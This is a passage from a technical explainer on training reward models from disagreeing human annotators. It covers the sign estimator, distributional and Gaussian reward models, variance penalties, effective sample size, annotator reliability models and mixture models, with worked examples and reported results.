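| Pairs ranked differently from average utility | 12% | 8% |
| Same, after increasing the variance of tastes twelvefold | 18% | 11% |

The first two rows are for 200,000 training labels. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each, even though only the grouping method used data on which labels came from the same person. The grouping method beat the standard loss with two groups, but its performance got worse with three or five.

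These results are encouraging because the researchers didn't force the personas' tastes to be symmetric. But the simulation is favourable to the sign estimator in other ways. Every simulated annotator follows Bradley–Terry with the same amount of randomness, and none gets tired or favours the answer on the left. The personas also didn't disagree much. On a random pair of answers, two random personas' preference probabilities differed by 10 percentage points on average. The sign estimator might do worse on a population with more conflicts like the one over the Pell Grant.

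A later version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human-feedback datasets, where the method predicts preferences more accurately than the standard loss and several models of user groups. This is evidence that the loss works outside a simulation, but it doesn't show that the method recovers average utility. A model's predictions are more accurate when it predicts the majority's choice, which is what this loss trains it to do.

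### Why it can't rescue a passionate minority

In the population where 70% value an option at +1 and 30% at −10, the option wins 51.2% of labels. The sign estimator and the standard loss therefore both rank it first, although its average utility is −2.3. The deviations from that average are asymmetric, at +3.3 for the majority and −7.7 for the minority.

The new loss may even make things worse. The standard loss gives the option a lead of only 0.05, which correctly reflects a nearly even split in the labels. With such a small lead, the KL penalty would keep the policy close to the reference model. The sign estimator discards the size of the majority, since it only requires the winner's score to be higher, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. A policy trained on its scores could give the option far more often.

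The symmetry assumption rules out the cases that make average utility attractive, which are those where a minority cares much more than the majority. If tastes are symmetric, the majority always prefers the option with higher average utility. One anonymous label per person can't show whether tastes are symmetric, because it doesn't show how strongly that person feels.

### Measuring how strongly people feel

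Asking the same person the same question several times can show how strongly they feel, if people with strong preferences waver less. Two answers per person are enough to measure persistent disagreement, as Saravanan and colleagues showed, but not to find the sign of average utility. Suppose that in one population, 70% of people pick an option with probability 0.7 and 30% with probability 1/30. In a second population, 70% pick it with probability 0.3 and 30% with probability 29/30. In both populations, the option wins half the labels, and 34% of people would pick it twice in a row. But its average utility, measured in log-odds, is −0.42 in the first population and +0.42 in the second. Asking a third time reveals the difference, since 24% of people would pick the option all three times in the first population and 29% in the second.

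*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats are necessary in general. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility that a developer wants to detect. The simple method of estimating each person's utility difference and averaging the results needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, because the individual estimates are biased when each rests on few answers. Better methods need only about log(1/Δ) repeats, and no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

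One of these methods replaces a person's estimated log-odds, ln(wins/losses), with H(wins) − H(losses), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. This avoids infinite values when someone always gives the same answer, and its bias shrinks exponentially with more answers per person. In the population with the passionate minority, its average estimate is +0.02 with three answers per person, −0.004 with four and −0.18 with ten. The estimate with ten answers has the right sign but is still far from the true value of −2.3.

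Current datasets fall far short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, spread over different prompts. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer would also distort the estimate, because they would appear to have very strong preferences.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, suggest recording how long people take to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person decides once noisy evidence for one option builds up to a threshold. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence builds up. In the same population, the minority would decide 4.6 times as fast as the majority on average, so their choices would stand out even if each person answered only once and anonymously.

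Choices and response times together can provably identify the average preference if everyone has the same threshold. In simulations and in a dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, a method that used both did about as well as one given the threshold in advance. For a method that used only the choices, more data eventually stopped helping, and the estimate was still biased.

Response times may be harder to interpret for chatbot answers. Annotators spend much of their time reading, so a slow choice may only mean the answers were long. An annotator who clicks without reading would appear to have a strong preference. People may also differ in how much evidence they want before deciding. The paper suggests ways to adjust for reading time and for these differences, but nobody has tested the method on chatbot preferences, and standard datasets don't record response times.

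### Whether average utility is the right target

This matters only if a developer should want to maximize average utility. Aouad and colleagues defend that goal with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that society's do too. Suppose also that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* likewise concludes that if one policy must serve different types of users, the best target is the average reward across types, though reaching it requires extra information about annotators.

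Echenique and colleagues add an argument from voting theory. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions, but his proof assumes we know only how each person ranks the options. If we can also compare how strongly different people feel, we can add up their utilities.

The weak point is comparing utilities between people. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, whereas a Bradley–Terry utility measures how consistently someone chooses. Someone who picks an answer 99% of the time has a utility difference of 4.6, and someone who picks it 75% of the time has a difference of 1.1, so the first person counts about four times as much in the average. That person may have more at stake, but they may also be a more careful annotator or follow a simple habit, such as always picking the longer answer. The theories avoid this problem by assuming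 that everyone's choices are equally random, or that everyone has the same decision threshold. Both assumptions are doubtful for real annotators.

Extreme preferences would also dominate the average. If 10% of people value an answer at −10 and 90% value it at +1, its average utility is −0.1, so the 10% outweigh the rest. This seems right if the answer would deprive them of a university education, but much less so if they are furious that a chatbot politely mentioned another religion. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and say that the Borda count's tendency to underweight them can be an advantage. Counting intensity would also give annotators a reason to exaggerate it.

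Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range would limit this influence. But with only two answers, each person would then count as +1 or −1. That is a majority vote, so the chatbot would again stop mentioning the Pell Grant.

The case for average utility is therefore stronger when strong preferences reflect real consequences for people, such as effects on their money or health, than when they reflect anger or habit. Comparisons can't distinguish these cases, even with repeated questions and response times. A developer who suspects that a minority has much more at stake would learn more by asking those people how the answer would affect them.

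## Reward models that represent disagreement

A developer who can't find out how much each person has at stake can still preserve the information that people disagreed, without knowing who gave which label. The simplest way is to change the reward model's training target. A more ambitious way is to have the model output a range of scores for each answer.

### Three ways to train on a split vote

Suppose three of four annotators pick answer y and one picks y'. The developer can record a majority label (y wins), keep the four labels as separate training examples, or use a soft label of 0.75. If d is the score of y minus the score of y', the losses are:

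- Majority label: −log σ(d)
- Four separate labels: −3 log σ(d) − log σ(−d)
- Soft label: −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d)

| Score gap d | Predicted share for y | Majority-label loss | Soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The majority-label loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty. The soft-label loss is lowest at d = ln 3, or about 1.1, where the model predicts the annotators' actual split. Using the four labels separately gives exactly four times the soft-label loss, so the minimum is the same. The only difference is that separate labels give a pair with five labels more weight than a pair with three.

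Soft labels have improved predictions in several settings, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), but the evidence for reward models is mixed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models on soft and hard labels from MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer to each prompt is clearly meant to be better. The 8-billion-parameter model was right more often when trained on soft labels than on hard ones (72.6% against 69.0%), but the 1-billion-parameter model was right much less often (44.7% against 58.6%). Soft labels improved the predicted probabilities more consistently, lowering their mean squared error in 10 of 12 comparisons across the two model sizes.

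A divided population and an indifferent one can also get the same soft label. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side. If two annotators pick y and two call a tie, the soft label is again 0.75, and the reward model learns the same gap of 1.1 although nobody prefers y'. Fang and colleagues also drop every pair with a soft label of 0.5, including those where annotators split two against two.

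### What standard reward models do with divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who published the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, tested whether standard reward models give a smaller score gap to pairs on which annotators disagreed. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs.

One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, using a single combined rating for each answer. The average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair was 1.57 points where nobody rejected the majority's choice and 0.86 where most annotators saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on those where each answer had an annotator who significantly preferred it. The gap was therefore about 85% as large when annotators were sharply divided as when they agreed.

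Zhang and colleagues checked whether a small gap between the rewards a Bradley–Terry model gives two responses could identify the pairs that sharply divided annotators. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Bradley–Terry model trained on | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
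|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| All labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |

Training on all labels made the models' predictions less decisive. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, the average predicted probability for the favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. It also fell where annotators agreed on a tie, from 0.66 to 0.58, and the gap remained useless for finding disagreement.

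Some of this failure is unavoidable because annotators sometimes disagree by chance, and no model can predict when. A model can do better only if some pairs divide annotators more than others and the text indicates which ones.

### Giving each answer a distribution of scores

A distributional reward model tries to predict this directly. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and a randomly chosen person's score for that answer follows a Gaussian distribution with those values. If the scores of two answers are independent, their difference is also Gaussian, with mean μ − μ' and variance s² + s'². The preference probability is the chance that this difference is positive:

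P(y ≻ y') = Φ( (μ − μ') / √(s² + s'²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The loss for a label is the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. With a mean gap of 1, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer y if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 76% if both are 1. It can therefore fit a split vote with large standard deviations instead of a small mean gap.

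The categorical version replaces the Gaussian with a fixed list of possible scores and a probability for each. To get the preference probability, the model adds up the chances of every combination in which y scores higher, plus half the chance of equal scores. This version can represent annotators split into two camps, for example by giving an answer a 50% chance of the top score and a 50% chance of the bottom one.

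Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced both versions in 2023 and tested them on HH-RLHF. Annotators labelled one half of that dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, so when a developer combines the halves, the instruction behind each label becomes hidden context. The researchers measured its effect with the share of variance that the answers themselves explain:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[s²])

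For the Gaussian model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the mixture. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² on the mixture therefore showed the conflict in both cases, although neither model was given the instruction behind any label.

They then used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. They scored each answer by its 0.01 quantile, the value that 99% of its distribution exceeds, instead of by its mean.

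| Reward model trained on the mixture | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, scored by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model's fall from 32.1% to 13.4% overstates the benefit, because the standard model's rate was only 25.1%. A standard model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. A developer who knows which instruction each annotator followed could therefore train two models and combine them. The low quantile is for cases where nobody recorded this. The experiment tested only which answers the reward models preferred and didn't train a chatbot on their scores.

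### Learning from ties and strong preferences

The 2023 loss ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike. Zhang and colleagues kept the Gaussian scores but changed the training.

They first dropped the assumption that scores are independent, since someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. The variance of the score difference becomes s² + s'² − 2ρss', where the correlation ρ rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They also treated a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Finally, they trained the model to match the whole distribution of labels for each pair.

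These ranges let the model distinguish people who are indifferent from people who disagree. Suppose two answers have equal means, so a soft label would be 0.5. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 23% will significantly prefer each answer.

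| | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Gaussian, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Gaussian, new training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1-to-5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new model predicted individual labels as accurately as Bradley–Terry. Its AUROC for detecting sharply divided pairs in MultiPref was 0.615, which is 0.16 higher than Bradley–Terry's but still weak, and part of the gain comes from Bradley–Terry doing worse than guessing. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are sharply divided. If the new model's scores are roughly Gaussian with the same spread for divided and other pairs, only about 19% of the pairs in the top-scoring 11% would be sharply divided.

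The most extreme predictions may be more useful. Zhang and colleagues ran the rating classifier on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and another 8 involved disagreement over an ambiguous request. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how common such cases are among randomly chosen prompts.

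### Why means and variances need an anchor

Win-or-lose labels don't uniquely determine the means and standard deviations in a Gaussian reward model. As with Bradley–Terry scores, adding a constant to every mean leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged, so a standard deviation of 2 means nothing on its own. Zhang and colleagues' fixed ranges remove this ambiguity of scale, because doubling every score would change the predicted share of ties.

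When each prompt has only two answers, the labels also can't show how the variance is divided between them. Suppose y has a mean reward of 1, y' has a mean reward of 0, and their variances add up to 2. The model predicts that 76% of people prefer y, however the variance is divided. If y has all the variance, the 0.01 quantile is −2.3 for y and 0 for y', so a cautious policy that compares these quantiles picks y'. If y' has all of it, the quantiles are 1 for y and −3.3 for y', and the same policy picks y. The model therefore has to infer the division from what it learned on other prompts.

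Fang and colleagues' solution is to judge answers individually as well as in pairs. They choose two quality thresholds, t₁ and t₂, which they call anchors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a person's score for an answer exceeds each threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding Gaussian quantiles, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s z₁

For example, the thresholds could be −1 and 1. If 84% of people put an answer above the lower threshold and 16% put it above the upper one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Annotators could provide this information by rating each answer as bad, normal or good.

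In simulations where the anchor labels came from the true distribution of scores, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. For real datasets, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. These are the results for their 8-billion-parameter models, where PPE-P is a benchmark of real users' preferences:

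| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench | Trained on MultiPref: PPE-P | Trained on HelpSteer2: RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer2: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| Gaussian, Skywork anchors | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |

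The anchors helped most on RewardBench after training on MultiPref, and made little difference to predictions of real users' choices. Identifying the variance may explain little of the RewardBench gain. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so training on its anchor labels also transfers a stronger model's preferences to the new model. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same labels would help separate the two effects, but none of the baselines were trained on them.

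The source of the anchors also changes what the variance means. The formula needs the share of people who put an answer above each threshold, whereas Skywork gives each answer one fixed score. The model can still learn a spread, because similar answers fall on different sides of a threshold, but that spread reflects how well the model predicts Skywork's scores. A developer would need anchor ratings from people to measure disagreement between them.

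### Distributions with more than one peak

A Gaussian has a single peak, so it fits badly when half the population loves an answer and half hates it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores for the same answer, and their distribution can have any shape.

They argue that human ratings need this flexibility. In HelpSteer2, 43% of answers received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, 28% had ratings in separate clusters and 24% had both low and high ratings. But three to five ratings are too few to show that a distribution has two peaks. Suppose every answer had the same single-peaked distribution, with 2%, 8%, 20%, 45% and 25% of people choosing the ratings from lowest to highest. Three annotators per answer would then produce nearly the reported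 figures: they would differ by two or more points on 46% of answers, leave a gap between their ratings on 28%, and give both low and high ratings on 25%.

The model's predictions are better evidence that some answers divide people more than others. It predicted separate clusters for 38% of answers whose ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63% of those with both low and high ratings. Its predicted distributions for helpfulness were also closer to the real ratings than one overall distribution applied to every answer, but for correctness the overall distribution did better on two of three measures. Wang and colleagues didn't include a separate Gaussian for each answer in this comparison, so the results don't show that the extra peaks were necessary.

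Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with a weighted ensemble of ordinary reward models. The ensemble is "pairwise calibrated" if the weighted share of models that score y above the other response equals the share of annotators who prefer y. For the three-to-one vote, three of four equally weighted models should score y higher. They train the first model on soft labels, train each later one on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights after each step.

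On four datasets, an ensemble of two to four models was enough to match the annotators' shares better than any single model that always predicts one winner. That baseline is easy to beat, since a single Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can predict a share of 0.75. The ensemble's main advantage is that each member ranks all the answers consistently, so a developer could train a separate policy on each.

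But the ensemble's members may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair of answers a, b and c. Half may rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, so b is nobody's favourite. Or half may rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, so a is nobody's favourite. Both populations produce the same pairwise shares, so a perfectly calibrated ensemble could contain the wrong rankings. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim only to match the shares.

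### Whether a policy should avoid high variance

A policy needs a single number to maximise, so the developer has to decide how the spread affects it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious rule by imagining an opponent who can make low scores more likely but pays a cost for changing the distribution. The cost is β times the KL divergence from the original distribution, and they set β equal to the strength of the policy's own KL penalty. The lowest total the opponent can reach is

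r_cautious = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

If the scores are Gaussian, this equals μ − s²/(2β). A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest possible score. Reversing both minus signs gives an optimistic rule, which for a Gaussian adds the variance term instead of subtracting it.

Penalising variance makes sense when the variance measures uncertainty from limited data, because the penalty then discourages the policy from exploiting poorly supported scores. Hahami and colleagues therefore say that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks this kind of uncertainty. The variance in Siththaranjan and colleagues' models is supposed to represent hidden context, such as differences between people. It remains even with unlimited data, and subtracting it penalises answers for being controversial.

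Whether that is desirable depends on who dislikes the answer and how much. Take the earlier Pell Grant example, where 20% of students gain 20 units from the information and 80% lose 1. Compare it with an invented answer that 80% of people value at 7.4 and 20% at −13.6. Both have a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 70.6. With β = 5, and a value of 0 for leaving the content out, the rules give:

| | Helps a minority a lot | Harms a minority a lot |
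|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Exact cautious rule | 0.1 | −5.8 |
| Lowest value for anyone | −1 | −13.6 |

The variance penalty rejects both answers equally. It scores the Pell Grant information at −3.9, although nobody loses more than 1 unit from seeing it. The exact rule includes the helpful answer and rejects the harmful one, because its score depends mainly on bad outcomes. But with β = 1, it would score the Pell Grant information at −0.8 and exclude it. A 0.01 quantile would also exclude it, because that score doesn't depend on how much the minority gains.

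This also explains why the low quantile worked on jailbreaks. The low scores there came from people judging whether an answer was harmful, and most developers would want such judgements to work almost like a veto. The same rule suppresses useful answers when the low scores come from a majority who are slightly bored by something a few people badly need. And a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons would not have learned that the minority gains 20 units.

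The measured benefit of a variance penalty is small. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean score and picked the best of several answers. Accuracy rose by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting, and by 0.16 points when choosing among 32 answers to questions that mostly had checkable solutions. Fang and colleagues report that using low quantiles also improved their selections, but they scored the results with another reward model, so the test doesn't show whether a minority would have been worse off.

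Using the spread to decide when not to trust the reward model helped more. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of cases with the most uncertain winner, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of that gain may not require a distribution, since a standard reward model could set aside the pairs with the smallest score gaps. But a developer can send the uncertain pairs to more annotators before training a policy on them. Flagging a pair unnecessarily then means collecting a few extra labels, while applying a variance penalty by mistake could remove an answer that some users need.

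## Models of individual annotators and groups

A distributional reward model can learn that an answer divides people even if the labels aren't linked to annotators. A developer who stores an anonymous code for each annotator can also learn which annotators share a taste and which are careless. The codes also show that a preference dataset contains less information than its size suggests.

### Correlated labels and effective sample size

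Two labels from the same person tend to be alike, because the same tastes lie behind both. Suppose each annotator gives m labels, for a total of n, and two labels from the same person have a correlation of ρ. The average of all the labels is then only as precise as an average over

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

labels from different people. This follows from adding up variances. If one label has variance v, the average of m labels from one person has variance (v/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], an expression that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to preference votes. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits to a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish.

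With ρ = 0.05, here are four ways to collect 10,000 labels:

| Annotators | Labels from each | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 196 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,681 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,897 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Hiring more annotators helps much more than asking the same ones for more labels. A hundred annotators can provide at most 100/0.05 = 2,000 effective labels, however many labels each one gives.

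The formula applies to averages over the population that the annotators came from, such as one model's win rate against another, and ρ depends on which average the developer is estimating. It may be large for how often people choose the longer answer, because someone who dislikes long answers pushes all their labels the same way. It may be close to zero for the win rate between two models that write answers of similar length, because the same dislike helps one model on some prompts and the other on the rest. A reward model therefore has no single effective sample size. It might estimate poorly how much people value length, but estimate how much they dislike factual errors almost as well as 10,000 independent labels would allow, because nearly everyone dislikes them.

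*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), which examines benchmarks for emotional text in several languages, shows that a large dataset from a few people can mislead. Three annotators each rated eight systems on 290 items, for a total of 6,960 ratings. Testing the differences between systems against the residual noise in individual ratings gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. But the annotators disagreed about which systems were better, and testing against that disagreement gave a p-value of 0.76. The second test is the right one if the three annotators stand for a wider population.

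If the developer cares only about those three people, their disagreement isn't sampling error, and more ratings from each do help. The same goes for anyone modeling one annotator's tastes.

### Reliability models and consistent minorities

The oldest use of annotator codes is to decide whose labels to trust. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene assumed that every item has one true label and that each annotator has their own error rates. Their method guesses the true labels, estimates the error rates from those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats. This is an example of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general way to fit models with unobserved quantities. Crowd-BT, published in 2013, extended the idea to pairwise comparisons.

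Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, apply it to language models. They assume that a collective preference exists for each pair, and that annotator k's label matches it with probability η_k, the annotator's reliability. If the model thinks the collective prefers the recorded winner with probability p, then

P(annotator k records this winner) = η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

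The first step of each round calculates the probability that the label is correct:

w = η_k p / [η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)]

The second step trains the policy with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on its opposite, and sets annotator k's reliability, η_k, to the average w over that annotator's labels. Suppose the current model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.2. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69 and training still mostly favours the recorded winner. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27 and training mostly favours the recorded loser.

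This works well for random mistakes, but the algorithm can't distinguish a consistent minority from a group of bad workers. Suppose answers differ only in length, and 80% of annotators always pick the shorter one while 20% always pick the longer one. Everyone's reliability starts at 0.9, the model starts at p = 0.5, and the model fits the weighted labels exactly in each round. The minority's estimated reliability is still 0.90 after the first round, then falls to 0.76, 0.41, 0.06 and nearly 0. The algorithm then treats every vote for a long answer as a vote for a short one, although nobody made a mistake.

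A real minority would agree with the majority on many pairs, so its reliability would not fall so far. But the pairs on which they disagree are the ones where the algorithm reverses the minority's labels. Cao and colleagues accept this and argue that, for an algorithm estimating a single preference, structured disagreement works the same way as noise. That is true of their algorithm, but the developer chooses whether to estimate a single preference.

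The method improved results with all four training algorithms that Cao and colleagues tried, on two base models. With DPO, it raised a Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge, from 28.5% to 35.5%. This 7.0-point gain depended on starting the reliability at 0.9, and the three other starting values gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points. These tests can't show what happens to a minority of annotators, because the datasets had no annotator codes and Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one virtual annotator.

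They also prove that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the model already predicts the collective preference perfectly. Without that assumption, if 74% of labels on a pair favour y, the collective preference could be 0.74 with perfect reliability, or 0.8 with a reliability of 0.9. In a separate check with simulated annotators, the estimates closely tracked the amount of random noise that the researchers had added, but random noise is the case that reliability models suit best.

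A related approach gives each annotator a temperature. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, several papers write

P(annotator j prefers y to y') = σ(β_j (r(y) − r(y')))

where a larger β_j means that the annotator follows the shared scores more closely. With a score difference of 1, someone with β = 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time and someone with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Fitting the model takes enough labels per person to estimate one extra number, plus a rule that fixes the scale, since doubling every β and halving every score changes nothing.

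This model cannot represent differences in taste. As long as β is positive, all annotators rank the answers in the same order and differ only in how random their choices are. An annotator who agrees with the shared ranking on half the pairs gets a β near zero, even if they would repeat every choice. Another limit, which Liu and colleagues point out, is that a person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Newer versions let β vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background, but they keep the shared ranking.

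Comparing annotators with an expert has the same weakness as comparing them with the majority. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, models careless labelling. In the model, an annotator who labels a share η of pairs carefully agrees with an expert with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how strongly annotators and experts lean the same way. If 70% of annotators and 70% of experts would pick the same answer in every pair, c is 0.16. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56% of the time. On three of the paper's four preference datasets, telling careful annotators from careless ones would take 100 to 500 checked labels per person, even under optimistic assumptions.

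They recommend giving annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they agree with themselves. A person with unusual but settled tastes passes this test. The expected rate of self-agreement is (1 + η(1 − δ))/2, where δ allows for honest wavering. If δ is 0.1, the two annotators above score 95% and 86%, a much clearer difference. But real wavering may be far more common. In the three-day retest described earlier, people repeated 68% of their choices. If all of them had been careful, δ would be 0.64, and the careless annotator's expected score would be 64%, less than four points below the careful annotator's 68%. A strict pass mark would then remove people with weak preferences along with the careless ones.

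### Mixtures of annotator types

A mixture model drops the idea of one correct ranking. It assumes several types of annotator, each with its own scores:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = Σ_k λ_k σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y'))

Here λ_k is the share of people who belong to type k. The developer usually doesn't know the types in advance and has to infer them from the labels.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that, with unlimited people but limited data from each, binary comparisons aren't enough to identify people's underlying preferences. Rankings of three or more answers are enough, even if they are incomplete.

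Asking people to choose among three answers can reveal disagreement that anonymous pairwise comparisons hide. In an invented example, half of a population values a short, a medium and a long answer at −2, 0 and 2, and the other half values them at 2, 0 and −2. In a second population, nobody cares about length. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so their anonymous comparisons look the same. Suppose each person instead picks a favourite of the three, with the chance of choosing an answer proportional to e raised to its value (the usual extension of Bradley–Terry). The medium answer then gets only 12% of the votes in the first population, because people with strong views in either direction rarely choose the middle, compared with 33% in the second.

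Linking two comparisons to the same person would also reveal the difference in this example, since someone who picks long over medium will probably pick medium over short. The general result still matters for data collection because most preference datasets consist of pairs, although participants in the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues each picked a favourite from four answers. The general result is consistent with the earlier finding that five answers are usually enough to identify two Bradley–Terry groups, because that finding assumes exactly two groups.

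Saravanan and colleagues explain that they use repeats and abstentions to test whether lasting disagreement exists at all, while Chidambaram and colleagues use rankings to identify what the different preferences are.

Chidambaram and colleagues also adapt DPO to find types and train a policy for each. In an EM method of this kind, the first step estimates how likely annotator h is to belong to type k:

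γ_hk ∝ λ_k × (probability that type k would give all of h's labels)

The second step trains each type's policy with the DPO loss, weighting each annotator's labels by γ_hk, and sets λ_k to the average of γ_hk. The two steps repeat until the assignments converge.

The more the types differ, the fewer labels it takes to identify an annotator's type. Suppose two equally common types pick the longer answer 80% and 20% of the time. An annotator who picks it in four of five comparisons has a 98% probability of belonging to the first type. If the types instead pick it 60% and 40% of the time, that probability is only 77%.

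The developer also has to choose the number of groups, and each additional group leaves fewer labels for the others. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Using a few large groups hides differences within each group, while using many small ones makes the estimates noisy. Aouad and colleagues had trouble with noisy estimates when they sorted their digital twins into more than two groups.

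The inferred types may not correspond to recognisable groups. EM searches for the division of annotators that best explains the labels, so one type might consist of annotators who rush or who happened to receive harder prompts. EM can also produce different types from different starting points. A developer can check for both problems by reading the answers that each type prefers and rerunning EM from new starting points.

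With a mixture, the developer has several policies and must choose which to give a new user. Chidambaram and colleagues also propose combining them into a single policy that limits the largest regret of any annotator type.

### Personal reward models

At the other extreme, each person could have their own reward model. Training a separate one from a few dozen labels would fail, so personal reward models share most of their parameters. Park and colleagues write person h's reward as

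r_h(x, y) = θ_h · ψ(x, y)

where ψ is a short list of features that everyone shares, and θ_h is the weight that this person gives to each. Their error bound has two main parts. One comes from learning the features and shrinks with the total number of labels from everyone. The other comes from learning the weights and shrinks only with the number of labels per person. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

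LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this on top of an existing reward model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives its equation as

P(user u prefers y to y') = σ(Δᵀ V w_u)

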